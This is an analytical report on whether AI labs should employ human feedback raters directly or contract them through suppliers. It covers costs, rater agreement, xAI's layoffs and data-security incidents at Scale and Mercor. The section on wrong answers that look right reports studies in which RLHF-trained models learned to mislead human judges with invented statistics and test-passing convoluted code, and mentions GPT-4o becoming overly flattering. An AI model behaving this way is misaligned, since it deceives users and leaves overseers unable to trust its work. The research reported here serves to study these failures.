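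The recruitment drive continued into 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that xAI was advertising in March for bankers, traders and credit analysts to join its annotation teams. By early June it had paused hiring for specialists. People with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that xAI did so because its recruiting operation could not process candidates efficiently enough, according to Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026). Bloomberg Law thought the pause might also mark a change in how the company develops its technology.

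Days later xAI replaced Pasini with Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service, Starlink. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes the team he took over as including "hundreds of experts". Nobody outside the company knows how many specialists the team had in September 2025, so their number may have multiplied. But the whole team had clearly not grown tenfold, which would have meant about 10,000 people.

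By then xAI belonged to SpaceX. In August, Musk told SpaceX's staff that the company would train Grok on its internal data, including their work. He said they should think of themselves as the model's parents, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). He also urged them to test the company's internal Grok tools and give feedback.

Learning from people whom the company already pays for another job is a limited substitute for employing trainers, although it looks almost free. An email about a rocket valve may show how engineers work, but nobody has judged whether it is a good answer to a question. Having engineers grade Grok's answers would take time away from designing rockets. SpaceX's staff also know little about many fields that Grok's users ask about, such as medicine. Collecting such data is also risky. Fortune (2026) noted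 that SpaceX had not explained publicly which information it would use or how it would handle it. Meta had started a similar programme in April and paused it in June, after it exposed employees' private conversations and performance data across the company.

### What the case reveals about employment

xAI's dismissals show how expensive it can be to employ people whom a lab may soon not need. It told the American workers that it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first. For some, this meant about 11 weeks' pay for no work. If all 500 of the people in the first round had worked full time at $35 to $65 an hour and received the full 11 weeks, the bill would have been between $8 million and $14 million. In the example with a 33% margin, a lab has to keep an employee fully busy for 57 weeks to save 11 weeks of her pay. At a 27% margin it would take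 three years. Almost half of xAI's tutors had been there for less than eight months.

A lab that bought the same work from a supplier could have ended it almost for free, as the client did when it stopped Katya's project after two days. The worker then bears the cost. Contractors who expect this may ask for higher pay, and the lab would then pay part of that cost.

If Bloomberg's sources explained the hiring pause correctly, it is also evidence about employing specialists directly. Much of a supplier's margin pays for finding and screening specialists, which xAI had to do itself, along with training them. SpaceXAI's undated job advertisement, *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, is for someone to guide each new tutor from accepting the offer through orientation and later training, so that the team can "scale rapidly".

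xAI also exchanged people who were relatively easy to keep busy for people who are harder to. Its generalists moved between video, audio, writing and Grok's personality as the need arose, while its specialists each worked on a dedicated subject. The change may still have been sensible if the generalists' work no longer improved the model much. But it made the team more exposed to changes in demand.

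Much of the rest reflects how one company was run. xAI gave trainers less than a day to take tests that would decide their future, and it promised that the cuts were over, then made more the same afternoon. Employing people did not require it to do either. Several senior members of the team had lost their accounts just before the layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that half of xAI's founders had left, at about the time it merged with SpaceX. Trainers were not the only people affected. In November the group dismissed about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

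The second round of cuts also makes it harder to blame the cuts on direct employment. Many of the people affected appeared to be abroad and working through outside agencies, so xAI was apparently cutting purchased labour as well as its own staff. xAI has never published what a useful hour from its tutors costs or how good their work is. The case shows that an employed team can be expensive to build and to shrink, but not whether xAI would have done better with a supplier.

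### Avoiding the margin without employing anyone

A lab could also contract with specialists directly and pay only for the hours it uses. It would avoid the supplier's margin and the cost of idle employees, but would have to recruit, pay and manage the contractors itself. If the supplier's margin is 27%, contracting directly is cheaper as long as this extra work adds less than 37% to the contractors' pay. If the margin is 33%, the limit is 49%.

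Some observers thought that OpenAI had brought human feedback work in house in 2025 with Project Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers helped teach its models to build financial models. The Deep View's *OpenAI ditches data labelers for Goldman bankers* presented the project as a way around the data-labeling industry and quoted a software executive who saw it as a shift towards vertical integration. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's experts are "recruited, managed and compensated by third party suppliers" (El Chmouri, 2025, *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, in Fortune). Mercury was therefore most likely outsourced too, though its workers were unusually well paid.

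It is still useful for thinking about what direct contracting would involve. The bankers earned $150 an hour and were each expected to submit one financial model a week. If a model took ten hours, the bankers would work about 50,000 hours in a 50-week year. A supplier with Mercor's 33% margin would charge $224 an hour, so OpenAI could save at most $3.7 million a year by contracting with the bankers itself. Employing them full time would make sense only if OpenAI had four times as much work for each of them and they wanted the job, and some were still studying for MBAs.

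Recruitment for Mercury involved almost no human contact. According to El Chmouri, applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on building a model. An AI company could presumably set up a similar process itself. Reviewers then checked each financial model and sent it back for corrections before it reached OpenAI's systems. This review probably took more skilled labour than the recruitment. Edwin Chen, the chief executive of Surge AI, told The Deep View that hiring experts is relatively straightforward and that the difficult part is building technology to refine their work into good data. He sells that technology, so he has an interest in saying so. xAI's trouble with its candidates suggests that hiring is also difficult at a larger scale.

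## Testing the quality of the feedback

The cost comparison assumed that every hour of a specialist's time is equally useful. A lab could reasonably pay more for employees if they catch mistakes that contractors miss, and it could save most of what it pays experts if they judge no better than crowdworkers. Researchers have often compared experts with crowdworkers but have almost never compared employees with contractors. To judge how much employing the workers itself would improve feedback, a lab therefore has to look at what causes bad feedback and whether employing them would change that.

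### What an agreement rate means

Much of this research measures how often raters agree, since many tasks have no answer key. Raw percentages overstate how reliable the raters are, because people sometimes agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of items on which two raters agreed and c is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

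When raters choose between two answers that are equally likely to win, the agreement expected by chance, c, is 50%. The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers then gives a kappa of about 0.45. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters 63% of the time on an early public dataset. That rate gives a kappa of 0.26. Raw percentages are even more misleading when the fault is rare. Two people who each mark 5% of answers as harmful at random will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be zero.

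Other measures are similar. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two raters. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters. Researchers often treat 0.4 as the lowest acceptable value and 0.6 as good, but these thresholds are conventions.

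### Experts compared with crowds

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a group of crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Both groups answered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

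One supporter had replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts and one crowdworker considered this dismissive. The other crowdworkers variously thought that it validated the speaker's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding.

Kumar and colleagues' figures are more encouraging than their conclusion that training crowdworkers did not close the gap with experts. Crowdworkers with an hour's training answered three of the questions. On two, their agreement with the experts' median answer (0.70 and 0.37) was higher than the typical agreement between two experts (0.53 and 0.29). On the third, it was clearly lower (0.51 against 0.76). Three questions is a small sample, and the median of three experts is more stable than any one expert's answer, which raises the crowdworkers' scores. Still, these results are weak support for the view that only experts can do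 such work.

Untrained crowds do worse. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of text summaries on four criteria, including coherence and factual consistency. The crowd did not distinguish between the criteria. Its agreement with the experts on consistency, measured by alpha, was −0.35, partly because the experts gave mostly high marks while the crowd used the whole scale.

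Someone who claims to be an expert may not be one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Hartmann recruited seven of them locally, from students who had done well in linguistics classes, and the rest through Prolific.

| Group | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Local students | 80.8% |
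| Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English language | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 69.0% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-declared experts | 86.2% |

There were so few students that their lead could be due to chance, and two of them had taken a related course. The other two groups are larger, and their results suggest that ticking a box for expertise was almost unrelated to a person's ability. Hartmann thinks many people did not realise that the category meant linguistics. A lab would learn more from testing people on the task itself, whether it hires them or a supplier does. The majority vote beat the average student, so a lab can sometimes make up for weaker raters by paying several of them to judge the same item.

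*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that crowdworkers who labelled more examples were generally more accurate, but most stopped after a few. This could be an argument for keeping raters for years, as an employer might. But careful people may also enjoy the work more and stay longer, in which case keeping a careless rater would not make her more accurate.

### When the experts disagree

Hiring experts does not guarantee consistent answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, but their intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.087 and 0.295 depending on the criterion, so less than a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025)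 reports an alpha of 0.32, a different measure of agreement, for ordinary crowdworkers judging another aspect of chatbots' behaviour.

The three raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a lab most needs a reliable answer. Interviews showed that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the patient talking, and the third gave more weight to the patient's culture. Averaging their scores hides these differences. A reply that gets 5, 3 and 1 has the same average as one that all three consider mediocre, although the first may be excellent by one clinical standard and dangerous by another.

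Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 supportive replies on three scales. They agreed closely on how well a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80), but much less on how far it endorsed the user (kappa 0.40).

A lab's response to disagreement among raters should depend on the role it gave them. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test when raters extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about a fact. It is the wrong test when they represent the public, because the public disagrees and the lab is trying to find out how much. In that case, if 60% of raters prefer one answer, the lab should record that percentage rather than just the winning answer.

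The psychiatrists could have been doing any of these jobs. If the lab has a policy on how chatbots should respond to people at risk, it can tell all three to apply it, and any remaining disagreement is error. An employer can teach the policy more thoroughly than a client can, through long training and regular discussion of difficult cases. Agreement would rise, but only because two of the psychiatrists had set aside their own approach, so it would not be evidence that the policy was good for users. To get that evidence, the lab should keep the three opinions separate and find out what happens to users.

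Experts may also be the wrong judges for some purposes. For nine of their questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine, the crowd agreed with those people more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have rated generously. But a reply can follow every guideline for empathy and still leave the person feeling misunderstood.

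### People who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement would remain even if a lab could find raters with identical tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better.

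If a person has a settled preference between two answers and reports it correctly with probability p each time, she gives the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If that is 68%, p is 80%. Two people who shared her preferences and reported them as accurately would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample was only 75 repeated comparisons, and the task was unusual because the answers drew on stored information about the user. But the result suggests that an agreement rate of around 70% may be close to the limit for everyday preferences, and that better recruits or contracts would not raise it much.

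Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check on them. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of AI answers and justify each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. A thoughtful-looking justification is therefore weak evidence that someone thought before choosing. Nobody has repeated the experiment with employees, but there is no obvious reason why they would remember their choices better.

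A lab could drop the least consistent raters to make its data cleaner, but this may also change the preferences the data appears to show. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view on whether content was harmful.

### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also be consistent but wrong, and a model trained on their judgments may learn to exploit their errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts an early example in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Changing who employed them would not have fixed this, because they needed a second camera angle.

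Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five Upwork workers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but after it people accepted far more of their wrong answers.

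| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The model had learned to invent statistics and to write convoluted programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. However, the models had not trained on the judgments of these hurried evaluators, and one of the reward models was based on the judgments of people who had worked without a time limit.

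A later examination of the code weakened the result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the reward models for the question task were never given the stories. The model in training was given such short extracts that it lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions, so it learned to be persuasive because it could not learn to be right.

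In one of the three settings, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. The newer model explains part of the difference, because misleading behaviour also disappeared when they cut the stories short again, though accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is in practice.

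The corrected version is still useful to a lab deciding whom to employ. A judge who cannot see the source has to reward whichever argument sounds best, and so does an employed lawyer who reviews a contract summary without the contract. Time also matters. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Allowing 15 minutes instead of three makes each judgment five times as expensive, and that increase is far larger than the few per cent a lab might save by employing the right number of people.

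Raters also tend to like being agreed with. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research on Anthropic's public dataset, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A lab can tell its raters to watch for flattery, and OpenAI now has contractors check ChatGPT's replies for it.

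Sometimes the rater isn't skilled enough to find tasks the model gets wrong. A linguistics expert told The Information that he used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, he found one or two. If he was paid for the same hours, each useful task cost roughly twice as much. Models have improved a lot since then, so the problem is probably worse now. Employing him would not make him a better linguist, though it might give him early access to the model and more time to learn its weaknesses.

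### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

When a rater secretly asks a chatbot for the answer, the lab pays a person's rate for a judgment it could have generated itself, and loses the independent opinion it wanted. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, the estimate was about 30% for a similar task. It fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use AI and added obstacles such as disabling copy and paste. These were anonymous workers doing small summarising tasks, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figures do not show how common the practice is among specialists.

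Some contractors hired to train AI have used AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. Two of the three worked for Mercor. Two said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one of the contractors showed Cox what appeared to be their own dismissal letter. "I just needed a little boost", this person said, adding that they felt no joy in the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

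OpenAI's projects rely on human reviewers to catch contractors who use AI. Internal instructions forbid the reviewers from using AI themselves, and from using AI detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work submitted suspiciously fast. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide next time, but withholding the reason also makes it hard for people who naturally write that way to defend themselves. Cox's sources said that many people had been caught, but nobody has published the share of contractors who use AI or how many of those accused were innocent.

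A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. This person felt guilty about doing the work at all and doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

An experiment by Wu suggests how much faulty feedback might matter. Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's public dataset after reversing some of the human choices at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a lab could easily overlook. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank faster. It halved with about 16% of choices reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

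A saboteur who always picks the worse answer reverses every choice, while a rater who picks at random reverses about half. For 16% of all choices to be reversed, about one rater in six would have to be a saboteur, or one in three would have to pick at random. So the contractor was probably right that one rater alone has little effect. Carelessness is a bigger danger than sabotage because it can affect many raters at once. It is also likely to be worst on close calls, and Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of choices did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

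Rubrics don't have this protection. If one lawyer writes the rubric for a task, the lab may use it to score thousands of attempts, and there are no other raters to outvote her. A lab should worry more about the motives of a few rubric writers than about those of ten thousand people comparing answers.

### Which faults employment would cure

Some of these faults come from a lack of skill or commitment, which an employer can influence, while others come from the task itself. The assessments in this table are inferences from the studies above and the earlier discussion of incentives, since nobody has tested them directly.

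| Fault | Would employment help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks the expertise she claims | Only if the lab tests people before hiring them | The same test for contractors |
| She skims | Somewhat, if she expects to stay | Golden questions |
| She passes off AI output as her own | Somewhat, for the same reason | Disabling copy and paste, checking unusually fast work |
| She chooses badly on purpose | Somewhat, since the lab would know her better | Several raters per item, review of every rubric |
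| She misunderstands what the lab wants | Yes, if she can talk to the researchers | Clearer instructions, a shared chat room |
| She has too little time | No | More minutes per item |
| She cannot see the source or the outcome | No | Better software and access to documents |
| Experts hold conflicting philosophies | Only by imposing one of them | Recording the disagreement |
| Her own preference is unstable | No | Repeated judgments, less weight on close calls |
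| The model knows more than she does | No | Stronger experts, tools that help them check |

Even where employing experts would help, the lab can often get much of the benefit in other ways, such as by improving their instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes a project that recruited experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour. At first, the three experts judging each answer all agreed on its correctness 61% of the time. After the researchers improved the instructions, unanimous agreement rose to 75%, with no change in who employed the experts.

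Pay can matter too. An article presented by CloudFactory, a company that sells managed labelling teams, describes an easy transcription task in which anonymous crowdworkers made a mistake in 7% of cases. When the researchers doubled the workers' pay, the error rate fell to just under 5%.

The strongest advantage of an in-house team is probably close contact with the people who wrote the instructions. Hartmann's guidelines classified "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated it as a general singular because another rule in the same guidelines implied it. Hartmann counted these answers as errors, then realised that the guidelines were inconsistent and revised them. The language models had mostly followed the instructions as written, so they would not have revealed the problem. An in-house colleague might have pointed it out on the first morning. A contractor could do so too if the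 supplier passed on her question, but on a project with an unnamed client, like Katya's, questions reach the people who wrote the instructions less directly.

Full-time work may have its own drawback. In a doctoral thesis on annotation, Beck found that raters became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they rated more statements. The effect was small, but an employee who rates statements full time would see many of them.

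### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given the same feedback work to employees and contractors of equal skill and compared the results. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. The researchers wanted a model that could read a customer review and list what the product was useful for. Seven of the authors labelled 2,000 reviews, and two commercial vendors labelled the same ones. The researchers then trained identical small models on each set of labels and scored them on a separate test.

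The model trained on the authors' labels scored 0.598 out of 1, while the models trained on the vendors' labels scored 0.296 and 0.179. The vendors had missed many uses, finding one in 24% and 18% of reviews, while the authors found one in about 30%.

It would be a mistake to attribute the large gap to employment, because the authors had discussed the task at length and had written both the guidelines and the test answers. Any vendor with a different but reasonable idea of what counts as a use would have lost marks. If a lab only wants raters to extend its own judgment, matching its answers is the right test, and the study suggests that a vendor may struggle to learn a standard from written guidelines. But the authors were researchers with a stake in the project, whereas a lab's newly hired trainers would start out knowing about as much as the vendors' staff.

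A lab could run an experiment to test whether employees give better feedback than contractors. It would recruit people willing to accept either arrangement, test their skill, and then assign them at random to a year's employment or to contract work through a supplier. Both groups would need the same hourly pay, instructions, software and time per item. The lab would mix in questions with known answers and count each group's errors on them.

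Suppose contractors get 10% of these items wrong, and the lab wants to be able to detect a fall to 7% among employees. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group has to answer this many items:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,351

This assumes that every answer is independent. In practice, some raters make more errors than others, so 20 answers from one rater carry less information than one answer from each of 20 raters. The standard correction multiplies the total number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per rater and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same rater. With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and each group needs about 3,900 items.

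| Known-answer items per rater | Raters needed in each group | Known-answer items in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,351 | 1,351 |
| 10 | 257 | about 2,600 |
| 20 | 196 | about 3,900 |
| 100 | 148 | about 14,700 |

Asking each rater more questions soon stops helping, because each group needs at least 135 people however many questions they answer. A lab with a dozen employed trainers therefore cannot learn much from comparing their error rate with that of a supplier's trainers. The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference. With 20 questions each, about 63 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take nearly 2,000.

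A large lab could afford the experiment. If one item in 20 has a known answer, each rater has to complete 400 items, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes per item. The lab would want nearly all of this work done anyway. The main extra costs would be preparing the known answers and employing almost 200 people for a year, some of whom might later have too little to do.

The lab should spread the known-answer items over the whole period, including the final weeks, when contractors have the least to lose by skimming. It should also track who leaves, because if careless contractors drop out early, those who remain will look better than the group the lab hired.

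The lab could compare the groups' judgment on close calls by using Kohlenberg and colleagues' method and training one model on each group's ordinary work. A third group, which took no part in the rating or the guidelines, would then compare the two models without knowing which was which. The lab could also give half the raters in each group three minutes per item and the other half 15, to see whether it gains more from changing who employs its raters or from giving them more time to read.

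## Protecting secrets and keeping supply secure

Raters do better work when they can question the researchers, see the source documents and try the model early. With that access, they also learn things that a lab would rather keep from its competitors, and a supplier that sends the raters learns many of those things too. A lab that depends on a supplier may also have to stop work suddenly if a rival buys a stake in the supplier or hackers break into the supplier's systems.

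### What a supplier can learn

Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* says labs give suppliers information including outputs of unreleased models, safety data, grading rubrics and product plans. The last column below is an estimate based on how someone could use each kind of information.

| Information | How the supplier gets it | Who might want it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
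| What an unreleased model can do | Comparing its answers | Rival labs | Until release |
| The model's weaknesses | Red-teaming, writing tasks it fails | Rival labs, criminals | Until the lab fixes them |
| Rubrics and guidelines | Writing or applying them | Rival labs | Possibly years |
| Research priorities | Seeing what the lab orders | Rival labs, investors | Months |
| Users' conversations | Reviewing them | Blackmailers, people who know the user | Indefinitely |

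A lab's orders can reveal some of its plans even if nobody leaks a document. If a lab orders 3,000 tax rubrics in one month, its supplier can guess what the next model is supposed to be good at. Rubrics are probably the most useful thing for a rival to obtain, because the rival can train its own model on them directly. Users' conversations are less useful to a rival, but a leak could hurt the users badly, and the lab couldn't undo that harm by releasing a better model.

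A lab's secrets can get out through the supplier's owner, through a break-in, or through workers who serve several labs.

### When a rival buys into the supplier

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would take a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which also supplied Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The $14.3 billion investment valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab and took about ten employees with him, but he stayed on Scale's board.

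Google was Scale's largest customer. According to Verdict, it accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million in revenue in 2024. It had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but within days of the Meta deal, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google intended to leave. Google had already held talks with several of Scale's competitors that week, according to the Reuters report in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Storyboard18, drawing on the same reporting, describes technology companies' fear that a competitor might learn their research priorities and product plans. xAI reportedly planned to leave as well, according to R&D World.

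OpenAI confirmed the following week that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but gave a different reason. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports a spokesperson's explanation that Scale did only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work and lacked the specialist expertise OpenAI now needed, and that OpenAI had already been winding the work down. OpenAI had an obvious motive to play down the deal's importance, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had signalled days earlier that it would keep working with Scale. However, Reuters had reported before the spokesperson's statement that OpenAI's decision was several months old, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*. OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence that labs leave when a rival becomes a part-owner. Google's reported plans are stronger evidence, because it had been about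 to spend a third more.

Scale tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, published on Scale's website, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. They added that Scale kept each customer's data separate, that outside firms tested its security, and that its conflict-of-interest rules provided for directors to withdraw from decisions when necessary. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

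These measures protect files and meetings, but Wang and his colleagues still know what they had learned about other customers' projects before they joined Meta. Customers also can't easily check that Scale keeps its promises. Scale has a good reason to keep them, since it would lose customers if they caught it sharing secrets, but that reason weakens as Meta becomes a larger part of its revenue. Simplify's *Scale AI* cites a Forbes estimate that the purchases Meta has pledged to make each year through 2030 equal nearly half of Scale's sales.

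Scale's revenue nevertheless rose to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Scale AI (2026) reported that its data business had done best in the second half of the year, after the deal, and was now profitable. Neither account separates Meta's spending from other customers', so the growth doesn't show that rival labs came back.

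The company has also become less focused on feedback work. Droege shifted investment towards AI applications for large companies and governments. In July 2026 the board chose Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, to succeed him. The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* predicted that the applications business would overtake the data business within 18 months. When it announced the appointment, Scale AI (2026) said its data still supported many major frontier labs, but did not name them. It also listed Wang as chairman of the board, so a senior Meta employee now chairs a company that sells to Meta's competitors.

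A rival can't buy 49% of a lab's own grading team, though it can offer the people in it better jobs.

### When thieves break in

In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor, the expert marketplace, through a piece of free software. LiteLLM is a library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and press reports suggest that the attack worked like this:

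1. Attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new versions, and stole login details.
2. On 24 March they uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to the public site from which programmers download such libraries. The site removed them after about 40 minutes.
3. Some computers automatically fetched the newest version during that time. The altered code searched them for passwords and access keys and sent these to the attackers.
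4. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ later said that it had taken Mercor's data.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected but did not answer questions about the Lapsus$ gang's claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). At that point, it was still unclear how the gang got the data.

The gang claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), using court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Samples the gang published also appeared to include messages from Mercor's Slack, where project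 managers talk to contractors.

The labs worried instead that the stolen files might reveal how they select data, instruct raters and train their models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the files contained such material. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and 茄子 reported in July that the work had still not resumed. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, Google was reportedly assessing the damage, and Anthropic made no public comment. All three were still customers in July.

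Google reportedly began to leave Scale within days of a competitor buying half of it, without any sign that Scale had leaked anything, yet it stayed with Mercor after thieves broke into its systems. Google may have reasoned that a supplier can fix a security hole but can't undo a competitor's stake. It may also have found Mercor's specialists harder to replace.

Many of the people whose data was at risk were contractors, and some sued. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in a California federal court in April, all filed by people who had found work through Mercor. By 22 April there were at least seven, according to Bindley (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. The exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers.

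Screenshots are a risk to labs as well as to workers. A marketplace that records its contractors' screens to check that they are working may also be storing pictures of the lab's confidential tasks, which someone could steal.

A lab that employed its own raters could still have installed the altered software, since programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. But a breach at one lab exposes only that lab's secrets, while a breach at Mercor could expose those of several, because it had worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

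### When workers know several labs' secrets

Contractors can carry information between labs without stealing anything. A few days after Katya's first project at Mercor ended, the company offered her another, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). Mercor had referred to the first project's customer only as "the client", so she could not have known whether the second project was for a competitor.

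A contractor who learned to mark down long answers from one lab's guidelines may keep doing so for the next lab. She may also adapt an old rubric to save time, and the second lab would then be paying for work that the first already has. Data vendors' customers are also becoming more varied. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants to sign up Chinese model developers as clients there, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

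An employee works for one lab at a time, so employment slows the spread of information about feedback work. It doesn't prevent the spread, because employees change jobs too. R&D World gives two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic and 64% for Meta, and a departing researcher probably knows far more than a departing rater.

The risk of a deliberate leak depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each contractor has a one in 1,000 chance of passing something to an outsider in a given year. With 10,000 contractors, at least one leak is almost certain. With 300, the chance is 26%. If employees are half as likely to leak, the chance is 14% with 300 employees but still 99% with 10,000. Reducing the number of people who see its most sensitive material would therefore help a lab much more than hiring the same contractors as employees.

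### Contractors who read users' conversations

One such leak, to the news site 404 Media, revealed how OpenAI uses real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes instruction guides, Slack channels and actual ChatGPT prompts from a project with hundreds of OpenAI contractors. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a user typed, which may include the whole conversation. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible answers.

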